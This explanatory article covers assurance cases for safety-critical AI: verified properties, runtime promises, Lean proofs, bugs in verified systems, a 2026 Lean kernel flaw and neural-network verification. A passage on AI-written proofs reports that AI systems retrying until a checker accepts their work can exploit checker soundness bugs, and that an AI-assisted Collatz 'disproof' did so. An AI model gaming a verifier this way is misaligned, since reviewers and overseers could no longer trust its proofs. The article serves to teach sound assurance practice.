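# Verified properties and runtime promises in assurance cases for safety-critical AI

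## What an assurance case is, and what can stand behind its claims

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. An assurance case for safety is usually called a safety case. For example, a case may show that a vehicle is safe on roads without showing that it is safe to drive across a field. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), published by the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) in Britain, uses much the same definition and adds that the argument should be "reasoned and compelling".

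The argument distinguishes an assurance case from older ways of approving a system, in which a standard lists the required evidence and the manufacturer produces it. Civil aircraft software is still approved that way, under guidelines known as DO-178C that set 71 objectives for the most critical programs. John Rushby (2017) remarks in *Assurance and Assurance Cases* that nobody has a good account of why the committees chose those objectives or why they work. In *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2015) considers the explicit argument the main novelty of an assurance case, because developers can adapt it to a particular system and to new techniques.

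Industrial disasters such as the Windscale reactor fire in 1957, the Flixborough chemical works explosion in 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire in 1988 did much to bring about the practice. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, date the demand for an argument to the 1970s and the idea of organising it around claims and evidence to the 1990s. Safety cases became common in nuclear power, offshore oil, railways and defence. In 2010 the US Food and Drug Administration issued guidance asking makers of infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's body, to submit safety cases. Driverless vehicles are a recent addition. According to a summary by the law firm Sidley, *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), permit applicants must now send the state a "comprehensive description" of their safety case, and officials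 may consult outside experts when reviewing it.

### The parts of a case

Suppose that a hospital buys a robot to carry medicines and linen along its corridors. The robot is an invented example. A planner chooses its route and speed. The planner is a learned component, meaning a part whose behaviour comes from training on data. Between the planner and the motors sits a short piece of ordinary software, the speed limiter, which reduces any request that is too high. The manufacturer's safety case includes these statements:

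- (a) The speed limiter never passes a command above 1 metre per second.
- (b) The robot runs only the approved version of the model.
- (c) The robot gives way to people.

A claim is a statement about a named system that can be true or false. Evidence is a record of an observation, test or analysis, such as a test log or a proof. An argument is an explanation of why the evidence, or a group of smaller claims, is enough to establish the claim above it. *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance* (Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues, 2019) defines an assumption as a claim that someone asserts as true without justification.

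Engineers often draw these parts as a diagram. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) came out of the University of York in the early 1990s, and Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) is its main alternative. In GSN, part of the robot's case would look like this:

- Goal, in a rectangle: no command above 1 metre per second reaches the motors.
  - Context: this robot, in the corridors of this hospital.
  - Assumption, in an oval marked "A": the processor executes the limiter's instructions correctly.
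  - Strategy, in a parallelogram: argue over every route by which a command can reach the motors.
    - Goal: the limiter never passes a command above 1 metre per second. Solution, in a circle: the proof.
    - Goal: the limiter on the robot is the version that the engineers proved. Solution: the installation record.
    - Goal: no command reaches the motors except through the limiter. Solution: the report of a wiring and software inspection.

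Solid-headed arrows run from each goal to whatever supports it, and hollow-headed arrows link a goal to its context and assumptions. CAE diagrams use claims instead of GSN's goals, evidence instead of solutions, and argument nodes instead of strategies.

The goal about other routes is easy to leave out. Without it, a technician's laptop might still be able to drive the motors directly, even if the limiter is correct and correctly installed. The smaller claims would then support the conclusion without establishing it, which logicians call an inductive step. Including the goal makes the step deductive, meaning that if the smaller claims are true, the conclusion must be true. Bloomfield and Rushby want every step in a finished case to be deductive where possible, because a reviewer can then trace any doubt to a particular claim and its evidence.

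A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim or the step from evidence to that claim, and the case must answer it. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish a rebutting defeater, which is evidence against the claim, from an undercutting one, which weakens the support for it. A log entry showing a command of 1.3 metres per second at the motors would be a rebutting defeater for the robot's top goal. If engineers did the proof on version 2.3 of the limiter but technicians installed version 2.4, that would be an undercutting defeater, because the goal might still be true but the proof would no longer be a reason to believe it. Rushby recommends keeping defeaters and the answers to them in the case itself, partly to counter confirmation bias, since the people who write a case usually want the system approved.

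SCSC warns that drawing an argument as a diagram does not make it sound. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry into the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in 2006, complained of charts yards long that had become an end in themselves, and of top goals that assumed the safety they were meant to establish. Similar weaknesses appear in safety cases for advanced AI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) cites a framework in which the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests on evidence with no argument connecting the two.

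### Verified properties, enforced constraints and runtime promises

The limiter is short enough for an engineer to prove claim (a). The proof covers every request the planner could send, including requests no tester would think to try. Claim (a) is then a verified property, meaning a claim that a proof or cryptographic check shows to hold in every case covered by a model of the system, given listed assumptions.

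A proof shows that code meets a specification, which is a precise statement of what the system must do. Suppose the engineer specifies that for every requested speed *v*, the limiter's output is at most 1. A limiter that outputs min(*v*, 1), the smaller of *v* and 1, meets that specification. But if the planner requests −3, meaning 3 metres per second in reverse, the limiter outputs −3, which is at most 1, and the robot backs down the corridor at three times the intended maximum speed. The proof is correct, but the engineer should have specified that the output must lie between −1 and 1.

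Every guarantee also has a trusted base, which is everything assumed to be correct without being checked. For claim (a), this includes the program that checked the proof, the compiler that turned the limiter's source code into machine instructions, and the processor. A claim about the robot's actual speed, which is what patients care about, has a larger trusted base because the motor controller must convert commands into wheel turns using a stored wheel size. If a technician fits wheels ten per cent larger without updating the stored size, a command of 1 metre per second moves the robot at 1.1 metres per second.

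Nobody has proved anything about the planner, which may request 3 metres per second at any moment. The speed limit is an enforced constraint on the planner. An enforced constraint is a rule that holds in operation, under listed assumptions, because of a mechanism that the constrained component cannot bypass. A proof of the limiter's code does not by itself establish that the limit is enforced. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) gives two conditions for an exact guarantee from gates, which are checks that receive each proposed action and can refuse it. Every relevant action must go through the gate, and the state that the gate checks must be the state in force when the action takes place.

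Claim (b) can also be an enforced constraint. When the robot starts, a small program could compute a cryptographic fingerprint of the model file, a short code that in practice changes whenever anyone alters the file, and keep the motors off unless the fingerprint is on the approved list. The trusted base would then include the start-up program, the fingerprint method and the people who maintain the list. The manufacturer might instead only promise in its contract to install approved versions. Claim (b) would then be a runtime promise, meaning a claim about how a model, developer or operator will behave in use, which no mechanism forces to be true. Its wording in the safety case would be the same either way, so a reviewer has to look at what supports the claim to tell which kind it is.

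Claim (c) is a runtime promise about the model. It is hard even to define what a proof of it would have to show, because the robot has to recognise people as varied as a nurse pushing a bed, a patient on crutches and a child sitting on the floor. Bloomfield and colleagues describe perception algorithms as "notoriously difficult to specify", let alone verify. Engineers can still enforce a related property. Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, propose that a car's collision avoidance could use laser or radar sensors with simple rules and no AI. A similar device on the robot could cut the motors whenever the scanner reports an object within half a metre ahead.

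That rule is narrower than claim (c). It concerns what the scanner reports, which may not match where people are. A robot that stops in a doorway and blocks a team moving a bed also satisfies the rule, though it has not given way. Huang makes the general point that refusing actions cannot make an action happen, so a gate can enforce a prohibition but not a duty to act.

"Verified property" and "runtime promise" are not standard terms, and other writers draw the lines elsewhere. Huang sorts claims by their strength:

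- An exact claim covers every run of a system under stated assumptions.
- A test-suite claim reports what happened on a named set of tests.
- A risk-bound claim limits the probability of a violation, with a stated confidence.
- A descriptive claim gives a statistic that establishes none of these.

Verified properties and enforced constraints would both count as exact, while the evidence for a promise about a model is usually one of the weaker forms. Winther and Fredriksen distinguish "safe AI", where the AI itself must be dependable, from "safe use of AI", where the rest of the system prevents harm whatever the AI does. The robot's speed limit is an example of safe use, while claim (c), without the scanner, depends on safe AI. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) urges developers towards safe use.

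### Strong promises and weak proofs

None of these distinctions separates certain claims from uncertain ones. The reversing robot's limiter was unsafe even though the proof was valid. Rushby cites studies of formally verified systems in which proof had removed one class of fault but left others. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, does not require proof, yet when Rushby wrote in 2017, investigators had traced no aircraft accident or serious incident to a flaw in software development, although flawed requirements had contributed to some.

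How much a piece of evidence is worth depends on whether it would have looked different had the claim been false. Bloomfield and Rushby express this with a measure due to Kemeny and Oppenheim. Write P(*e* | *c*) for the probability of seeing evidence *e* if claim *c* is true, and P(*e* | ¬*c*) for the probability of seeing it if *c* is false. The weight of the evidence is

(P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | ¬*c*)) / (P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | ¬*c*)).

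The result is close to 1 when the evidence strongly favours the claim, 0 when it favours neither side, and negative when it counts against the claim.

For claim (c), suppose the hospital has recorded 2,000 encounters between the robot and people, and the robot gave way every time. A robot that always gives way would produce that record with probability 1. A robot that fails once in 500 encounters, each independent of the others, would produce it with probability 0.998 to the power 2,000, or about 0.018. The evidence has a weight of about 0.96 against that alternative, which is strong support for a promise. The weight is only about 0.10 against a robot that fails once in 10,000 encounters, because such a robot would probably have produced the same record. The weight of 2,000 trips along empty corridors at night would be zero, because a robot that fails to give way to people would complete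 them just as well as one that always does. Bloomfield and Rushby do not advise calculating such numbers in most cases, but they think the questions behind them are worth asking each time.

The record itself can also be incomplete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) treats the completeness of a log as separate from its integrity. If the robot writes its entry at the end of each delivery, a delivery that ends in a collision may leave no entry. A cryptographic seal could show that nobody had altered the 2,000 entries, but not that every delivery had an entry.

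Proof has a practical advantage when the system changes. A deployment is a specific combination of model, prompt, tools, permissions, software and environment, and changing any of them makes a different deployment. If the manufacturer retrains the planner, the 2,000 encounters are evidence about the old deployment, and someone has to argue that they are still relevant to the new one. The limiter's proof still holds, provided that the limiter and the things it depends on stay the same, because it covers every request any planner could make.

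### Where a proof sits in a case

Rushby divides the question of whether a system does what its customer wants into four claims. For the robot's speed they come out as follows:

1. The requirements satisfy the customer's intent. The hospital wants nobody hurt, and has settled on a limit of 1 metre per second as part of achieving that.
2. The assumptions correctly describe the world. The wheels are the size the controller expects, and the floors are level enough for the motors to hold the robot back.
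3. The specification satisfies the requirements, given the assumptions. Limiting the commands does limit the speed, in reverse as well as forwards.
4. The implementation satisfies the specification, given the assumptions. The limiter's code does what the specification demands.

Engineers use "validation" for work on the intent and the assumptions, and "verification" for work on the specification and the implementation. The proof of the limiter addresses the fourth claim, and mathematics may also help with the third if someone writes the requirements down formally. A reviewer needs other kinds of evidence for the intent and the assumptions, such as interviews with ward staff or measurements of the floor.

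Even for the fourth claim, the proof is not enough on its own. On his web page at the research institute SRI, Rushby explains that formal verification shows one formal model, typically of an implementation, to be consistent with another, typically of a specification. Within an assurance case, he writes, "that's an item of evidence". Other parts of the case must establish that the model matches the real implementation, and that the formal specification accurately states what the rest of the case takes it to state. They must also show that the verified version is the one in use, that the proof tools are sound and that the assumptions hold.

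A proof therefore sits at the bottom of the tree, alongside test reports and inspection records. Rushby wants reviewers to weigh it as they weigh other evidence, and to use logic for the steps above. In those steps, a claim counts as established only if every claim beneath it is. The robot's top goal depends on all of the proof, the installation record and the inspection report, so a flawless proof cannot make up for a careless inspection.

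The Boeing 737 MAX shows how much can go wrong outside the part that a proof covers. Its MCAS software pushed the aircraft's nose down in certain manoeuvres. According to Rushby's account on the SRI page, written while the two fatal crashes were still being investigated, Boeing first intended MCAS to act only when both the angle of the wing to the airflow and the g-forces passed a limit. Boeing later extended it to gentler manoeuvres and dropped the g-force condition. MCAS then depended on a single angle sensor, so a fault in that sensor could trigger it in routine flight. As far as anyone knew, the software had met its requirements. A proof of the code against those requirements might well have succeeded without making the aircraft any safer.

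## Machine-checked proofs of software

A machine-checked proof of a program is a mathematical argument that the program meets its specification, written in enough detail for another program to check every step. It requires a specification, a model of the code and a proof checker. Engineers have used tools such as Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Dafny for this. Many recent examples use Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant (a tool for writing and checking proofs).

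### Proving the speed limiter

If the hospital robot's speed limiter works in whole millimetres per second, its limit is 1,000. One line of code is enough to apply that limit to a requested speed *v*, whether forwards or in reverse:

limit(*v*) = max(−1000, min(*v*, 1000))

The inner step lowers any request above 1,000 to 1,000, and the outer step raises any request below −1,000 to −1,000.

The specification is harder to get right than the code. Suppose it requires only that the output lie between −1,000 and 1,000. A limiter that always outputs 0 meets that requirement, and the robot never moves. So does a limiter that responds to a request for 1,500 forwards with 1,000 in reverse. The engineer can exclude both by fixing the output for every request:

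- If *v* is below −1,000, the output is −1,000.
- If *v* is between −1,000 and 1,000 inclusive, the output is *v*.
- If *v* is above 1,000, the output is 1,000.

The safety claim follows from these three lines. In Lean, the engineer would write it as

```
theorem limit_in_range (v : Int) : -1000 ≤ limit v ∧ limit v ≤ 1000
```

where `(v : Int)` means "for every whole number *v*" and `∧` means "and". The full specification is about as long as the limiter itself, so proof gains little here over careful reading. The gain is larger when a short specification covers a long program.

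A proof is about mathematical objects, so the engineer also needs a model of the code, and the model can differ from the code that runs. In the theorem above, *v* can be any whole number. Suppose the real code first copies the request into a 16-bit variable, which can hold only numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. If the planner malfunctions and requests 65,000, the stored number wraps round to −536. The limiter passes that on because it is within range, and the robot backs away at about half a metre per second, even though the proof about whole numbers is still valid.

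In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) reduce this kind of mismatch by using tools to translate code from the programming language Rust into Lean. The translation represents overflow as an explicit failure, which the proof must handle. However, the translator becomes part of the trusted base. They cite an independent analysis in which one of their two translators, Hax, departed from Rust's real behaviour for certain patterns of code, and they kept to simpler code where they considered Hax reliable.

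The proof of the limiter covers the three kinds of request one at a time. If *v* is above 1,000, for example, the inner step gives 1,000 and the outer step leaves it unchanged. Klaus and colleagues report a similar proof about real software. In February 2026 an AI prover called Aleph proved that a function in Plonky3, a cryptographic toolkit, never returns more than a set maximum. The function ends by returning the smaller of two numbers, *a* and *b*. Aleph first proved that the result can never exceed *b*, by treating the cases *a* < *b* and *a* ≥ *b* separately, and then used this result in the main proof.

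Lean records a finished proof as a series of elementary logical steps. A small program called the kernel checks these steps and does nothing else. The Lean reference manual explains that mistakes in the much larger programs that help people find proofs therefore do not threaten the soundness of the result. The kernel checks a proof the same way whether a person or an AI found it, so the limiter's trusted base does not include the proof's author.

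### Where researchers found bugs

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In each system, several servers store copies of the same data and follow a protocol to keep the copies consistent. The researchers read the code and tested it while duplicating network messages, interrupting disk writes and simulating operating system errors. They found 16 bugs, none in the implementation of the protocols.

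"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" attributed eleven bugs to the "shim layer", the mostly unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk. Verdi's shim layer replaced its saved copy of the data after every 1,000 events. It erased the old copy before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost the data. Chapar's servers exchanged updates by a method that can drop or repeat messages, although the protocol assumed a reliable network. A repeated message could overwrite new data with old.

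One of the eleven bugs was closer to the proved part of the system. A function that Verdi's tools had generated from verified code ran out of memory when a recovering server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof did not cover the function's memory use.

Two bugs were in specifications. IronFleet's servers had a safeguard against carrying out the same request twice. Fonseca and colleagues disabled it by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification because the specification did not require the safeguard. IronFleet's developers replied that they already knew this and did not consider it a bug, since they interpreted the property they had proved differently. They then added a comment to the code to clarify this limit. Someone who had read only that IronFleet was verified could easily have assumed that the proof covered more than it did.

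The last three bugs were in the verification tools. IronFleet's build tool read only the first message in the verifier's report, so it missed a second one warning that the prover had crashed. It then passed every program as verified, even one that asserted a falsehood. The prover crashed because the developers had packaged it with incompatible libraries. Fonseca and colleagues recommend testing the tools with programs that should fail verification, on the same machines that build the final software.

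They attribute the absence of protocol bugs to redundancy, since verified code can violate a proved property only if someone makes a mistake in the code and a matching mistake in the specification or the verifier. For comparison, they examined a year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems. Of the 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing this total with the 16 bugs found in the verified systems, because the unverified systems were larger and had many more users.

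In an earlier study with a similar result, Yang and colleagues tested 11 compilers and found more than 325 bugs. Eleven of the bugs were in CompCert, a C compiler whose developers had proved that it preserves the meaning of the programs it translates. According to kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, CompCert's verified optimisation stages had no bugs, while its unverified front end did.

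The same blog post describes an April 2026 experiment on lean-zip, a file-compression library that ten AI agents had written and proved correct in Lean. One of the library's main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than 1 gigabyte and then decompressing the result gives back the original. Taken alone, that theorem would also be true of a program that copied the data unchanged both times. It covers the decompressor only on files that lean-zip's own compressor produced, and an attacker's file may not be one of them. Other proofs cover the compression format itself.

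The blogger removed the theorems and documentation, so that the AI agent doing the testing would not know that anyone had verified the code. The agent then fuzzed the library, which means running it on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs. Sixteen fuzzers made 105,823,818 runs in about 19 hours. They found no memory errors in the verified code, but they did find two bugs outside it:

- The part that reads ZIP archives had no theorems at all. A file of 156 bytes could claim to contain several exabytes of data, and the program crashed when it tried to reserve that much memory.
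- The Lean runtime, which is C++ code that every Lean program relies on, could write past the end of a block of memory. To store *n* bytes it reserved *n* + 24. With *n* at its maximum of 2^64 − 1, the sum wrapped round to 23, so the runtime reserved 23 bytes and then tried to read in far more. The bug affected every version of Lean up to that date.

The clean result for the verified code is weaker evidence for the proofs than 106 million runs might suggest, because a version of lean-zip with no theorems might well have produced the same result. Fuzzers mainly detect crashes, hangs and memory errors, and can miss a program that returns the wrong answer without crashing. Lean's design also prevents most memory errors, even in code without proofs.

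People can disagree about which code counts as verified. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (February 2026) described five vulnerabilities in CE Labs' cryptographic libraries. CE Labs replied that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. A reviewer who sees the phrase "verified library" should therefore ask for a list of the files the proofs cover.

The developers of seL4, a small operating system kernel, published such a boundary when they announced their main proof in 2009. (An operating system's kernel controls memory and devices, and is unrelated to a proof checker's kernel.) They assumed that the C compiler, the assembly code, the startup code, the management of the processor's caches, and the hardware were correct. For some processors, they later extended the proof to the compiled program, so they no longer had to assume that the compiler was correct.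 If the robot's manufacturer used seL4 to stop the planner from tampering with the limiter's memory, the safety case would have to justify the remaining assumptions for the robot's hardware.

### The 2026 flaw in Lean's proof checker

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published what appeared to be a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture states that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did nanoda, a separate checker by Chris Bailey. But the disproof was invalid and relied on a bug in Lean's kernel.

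*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's chief architect, Leonardo de Moura (2026), gives the bug's history. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's code to a short proof of "False", a statement that is false by definition, and reported the bug. In ordinary logic, anyone who can prove a false statement can prove any statement. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later and released it the same day in version 4.32.2, according to the release notes (Lean, 2026).

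The flaw was in how Lean's kernel checked definitions of new kinds of data. Lean allows a definition to place one kind of data inside another, as in a tree whose branches are a list of smaller trees. To check such a definition, the kernel builds a simplified version of it. This version left out parts that the stored data never used, so the kernel never checked them. Someone could put an invalid expression in one of those parts and use it to derive a contradiction. Lean's ordinary front end would have rejected the definition, but code that runs while Lean builds a project can send definitions straight to the kernel.

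Nanoda did check the part that Lean's kernel missed, but the copy that accepted the disproof was a week out of date and had an unrelated bug. That bug made it wrongly accept an expression in the disproof that the kernel never examined. Another programmer had reported the nanoda bug, and it was fixed a week before the Lean bug was reported. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report.

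The episode set off an argument about whether second checkers are worth having. Two days after the fix, Paulson (2026) wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. According to de Moura's account, published on 1 August, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to find more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. This partly answers Paulson by showing that a second checker could save someone from a false proof, although the mistakes came from a deliberate search and so do not show that one has done so in ordinary use.

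A second checker adds more assurance when its developers wrote it independently of the first. The checker lean4lean shared a flaw with the official kernel because its author had copied that part of the design. Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* records a different flaw, which was still present in version 4.33.0 of the official kernel. Kernels that derived the relevant rule directly rejected the faulty proof.

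The July flaw does not make older Lean proofs false. Someone writing a proof in good faith would be very unlikely to send a malformed definition straight to the kernel. But acceptance by an affected version is no longer enough to show that a proof is valid. In a safety case that relies on such a proof, the flaw is an undercutting defeater. In the security advisory *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, Brossard (2026) recommends rechecking existing proofs on a corrected kernel where security depends on them. Lean's developers also advise updating nanoda.

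Rechecking a proof once may not be enough. The Lean (2026) release notes for version 4.33.0, dated 10 August, list several more fixes to the kernel. At least one of these flaws could also get past comparator, Lean's recommended tool for checking proofs from untrusted sources, unless the user ran an external checker too. A safety case should therefore record which versions of which checkers accepted each proof, so that someone can tell whether a newly discovered flaw affects that proof.

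Lean's developers have since made rechecking easier. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, describes a command that rechecks a project with the official kernel and four others. One of the four, con-leche, has a consistency proof that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote under close human supervision. The proof rules out programming mistakes in con-leche's checking code if the set theory behind it is consistent. Bugs in Lean's compiler or runtime could still make con-leche go wrong. To reduce that risk, the developers also produced a version in Rust, which uses a different compiler and runtime.

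Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed that a bug in Lean's runtime made its editor mark a nonsensical short proof as correct. The bug was in a low-level function for cutting up text, outside the kernel, and affected every stable version up to 4.33.1.

### Proofs written by AI

Before AI systems could write proofs, verification took so much expert labour that few projects attempted it. In *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems*, Huang, Ebersold and colleagues (2023) report 31.2 person-years for seL4 and 6 for CompCert. The software for the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England took 250 person-years.

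By late 2026, verifying software took much less work. In a talk that June, Lean's developers described how Ilya Sergey had verified the part of the Move programming language that checks how programs use references to data. The work ran to 39,000 lines and took 27 working days with Claude's help, compared with an estimated five or six months without AI. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs came to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). That is nearly 1.5 million lines per library, far more than anyone will read.

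If the checker is sound, nobody needs to read the proofs, but people do need to read what the proofs establish. A proof of "security properties" may show much less than that a library does its job correctly. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and assumptions. Klaus and colleagues had seen this in their own project earlier that year. Their AI provers handled routine steps well, but people still chose the specifications and worked out the facts that stay true each time a loop repeats.

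Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean accepts as well-formed. It looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove that version, so the mistake would soon be found. A statement that is too weak, such as the requirement that the robot's speed be "at most 1", is more dangerous because the proof succeeds.

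A proof can also be correct but establish something other than the paper's main result. In October 2026 OpenAI released a large collection of mathematics papers, of which about 290 came with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for around 38 of them does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. In another case, the statement of one theorem about finite groups depended on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and according to Xena there was no known claim that anyone had checked all the important ones.

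The Lean manual classes AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed as potentially "malicious", along with code written to mislead. An AI system that keeps trying until the checker accepts its work may find a bug in the checker, whether or not anyone intended it to. Brossard quotes de Moura as saying AIs are "really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels".

Lean's comparator tool lets a reviewer write the theorem in one file while the AI system supplies the proof in another. Comparator then checks that the proof establishes the same theorem and uses only permitted axioms, and that Lean's kernel accepts it. For the robot, an independent assessor could write the three lines about the limiter and leave the proof to the manufacturer's AI. If one AI system wrote the code, the specification and the proof, it might make the same mistake in all three, and much of the redundancy that Fonseca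 and colleagues describe would be lost.

A reviewer can also test a specification by deliberately breaking the code, as Fonseca and colleagues did with IronFleet. Suppose the engineer deletes the part of the limiter that handles reverse. If the specification requires only that the output be at most 1,000, the damaged limiter still satisfies it, which shows that the specification doesn't cover reverse. With the full specification, the proof would fail.

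AI can also shrink the trusted base. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes an AI-assisted proof that covers a complete compiled program for the x86 processors found in most PCs. The proof is about the machine instructions themselves, so reviewers don't have to trust the compiler, though they still have to trust the model of how the processor and operating system behave.

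### Where faults lie and how often systems fail

These studies are good evidence about where to look for faults. For the robot, a reviewer should look first at the code that reads the planner's requests, the limiter's specification, and the tools that built and checked the limiter. A second review of the proof's individual steps would probably find fewer faults.

The studies do not show how often verified systems fail. Fonseca and colleagues examined three research prototypes and counted the bugs they could find, but did not measure hours of service or the number of requests handled. They concentrated on source code and specifications, so they may have missed faults in the operating system or hardware. Some of the bugs they found appear only in rare conditions, such as a server falling half a million requests behind, and how often that happens depends on who is running the system.

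The lean-zip experiment included many runs, but the fuzzers generated inputs meant to trigger failures. The 156-byte file that crashes the archive reader might never reach an ordinary user, though an attacker could send it every day. Neither study therefore supports an estimate of the chance that the robot's limiter will fail on its next delivery, and deriving a probability from a proof requires a separate argument.

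## Proofs about neural networks and models of autonomous systems

It is much harder to prove things about the hospital robot's planner than about its speed limiter. The planner is a neural network whose behaviour depends on thousands or millions of parameters, which are numbers set by training, and nobody can predict what the planner will do by reading them. But once training has finished, the network is a fixed mathematical function, so engineers can prove some statements about it.

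The property to be proved is usually that for every input *x* in a region *D*, the output *f*(*x*) lies in a set *S*. For the planner, *D* might contain every scanner reading with an object less than half a metre ahead, and *S* might contain every speed request of 0.2 metres per second or less.

### A proof about two neurons

Suppose a tiny network decides how sharply the robot turns back towards the middle of a corridor. Its input *x* is the robot's position, from −1 at the left wall to 1 at the right wall. It has two neurons, *a* and *b*, and its output is their sum:

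- *a* = max(0, *x*)
- *b* = max(0, −*x*)
- turn = *a* + *b*

The engineer wants to prove that the turn never exceeds 1.5. This is true, because at least one of the neurons is always 0 and the other is never more than 1.

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, works out a range for each quantity in order. Since *x* is between −1 and 1, *a* and *b* are each between 0 and 1, so their sum is between 0 and 2. That range is correct, but it includes values above 1.5, so the proof fails. The bounds are loose because the method treats *a* and *b* as independent, even though *a* reaches 1 only at the right wall and *b* only at the left, and the robot can't be at both walls at once.

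One remedy is to split the region. If *x* is between −1 and 0, then *a* is 0 and *b* is at most 1, so the turn is at most 1. The same bound holds for *x* between 0 and 1, with *a* and *b* swapped. Together, the two cases prove the property.

The other remedy is to write the bounds on *a* and *b* in terms of *x*. When *x* is between −1 and 1, *a* is at most (*x* + 1)/2 and *b* is at most (1 − *x*)/2. When the engineer adds these bounds, *x* cancels out, which shows without any splitting that the turn is at most 1.

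Today's best tools combine straight-line bounds like these with splitting. Splitting can take a lot of computation because each neuron can be in either of two states, so a network with 300 neurons has up to 2^300 combinations. A tool is sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if, given enough time, it can determine whether any given property holds. Interval bounds are sound but not complete, as the example shows.

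### From ACAS Xu to larger networks

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, an early tool for proving properties of neural networks with ReLU activations. It avoids examining most of the combinations of active and inactive neurons. They tested it on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons, five inputs that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, and five outputs that score the possible advisories. The network recommends the advisory with the lowest score. One property requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed value when the other aircraft is far away and much slower.

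The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools have now settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. One of them, PyRAT, proved each of the first 45 in under three seconds. The answer to 47 of the 186 was a counterexample, an input on which the network breaks the property.

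Eleven teams entered the July 2026 competition, up from the eight that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reported a year earlier. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. Vibecheck, which its developers made in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108. The winner's results on five sets of questions show how much depends on the network and the property:

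| Networks | Parameters | Property | Time limit per question | Proved | Counterexample found | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Scores stay within set limits in given traffic situations | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same label after tiny changes to an image | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 200 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | Same label after small changes to an image | 480 seconds | 0 | 36 | 45 |
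| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Same label after small changes to an image | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 200 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Same label after changes to between one and all of the pixels | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 18 |

The difficulty clearly depends on more than size. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, contain more complicated operations than the older image classifiers. The set of transformer questions also excludes any that a simple method could prove, so the scores are not directly comparable. Even the largest network in the competition is far smaller than a language model with billions of parameters.

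Developers can train a network to make proofs about it easier, but the proofs still cover only some of its answers. The competition's organisers describe an image classifier trained this way that classified 83.5% of test images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, a tool could also prove that the answer stayed correct when each pixel changed by up to 2 steps on a 255-step scale. A similar network trained for changes of up to 8 steps classified only 57.2% correctly, with proofs for 35.5%.

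The tools themselves make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 wrong verdicts or missing counterexamples from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum and one from α,β-CROWN. Another entrant, SobolBox, can report a property as true after searching for violations and finding none, a result its developer calls "high-confidence but unsound". On the vision transformers, ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions, while no other tool reported more than 123. The question-setters had removed cases with easily found counterexamples, so the scores don't show whether all of ACT's proofs were valid.

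A reviewer therefore needs to know which tool and method produced a "verified" result. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check, as Lean's kernel checks proofs about software. Without such a proof, the whole verification tool is part of the trusted base.

### When the deployed network uses different arithmetic

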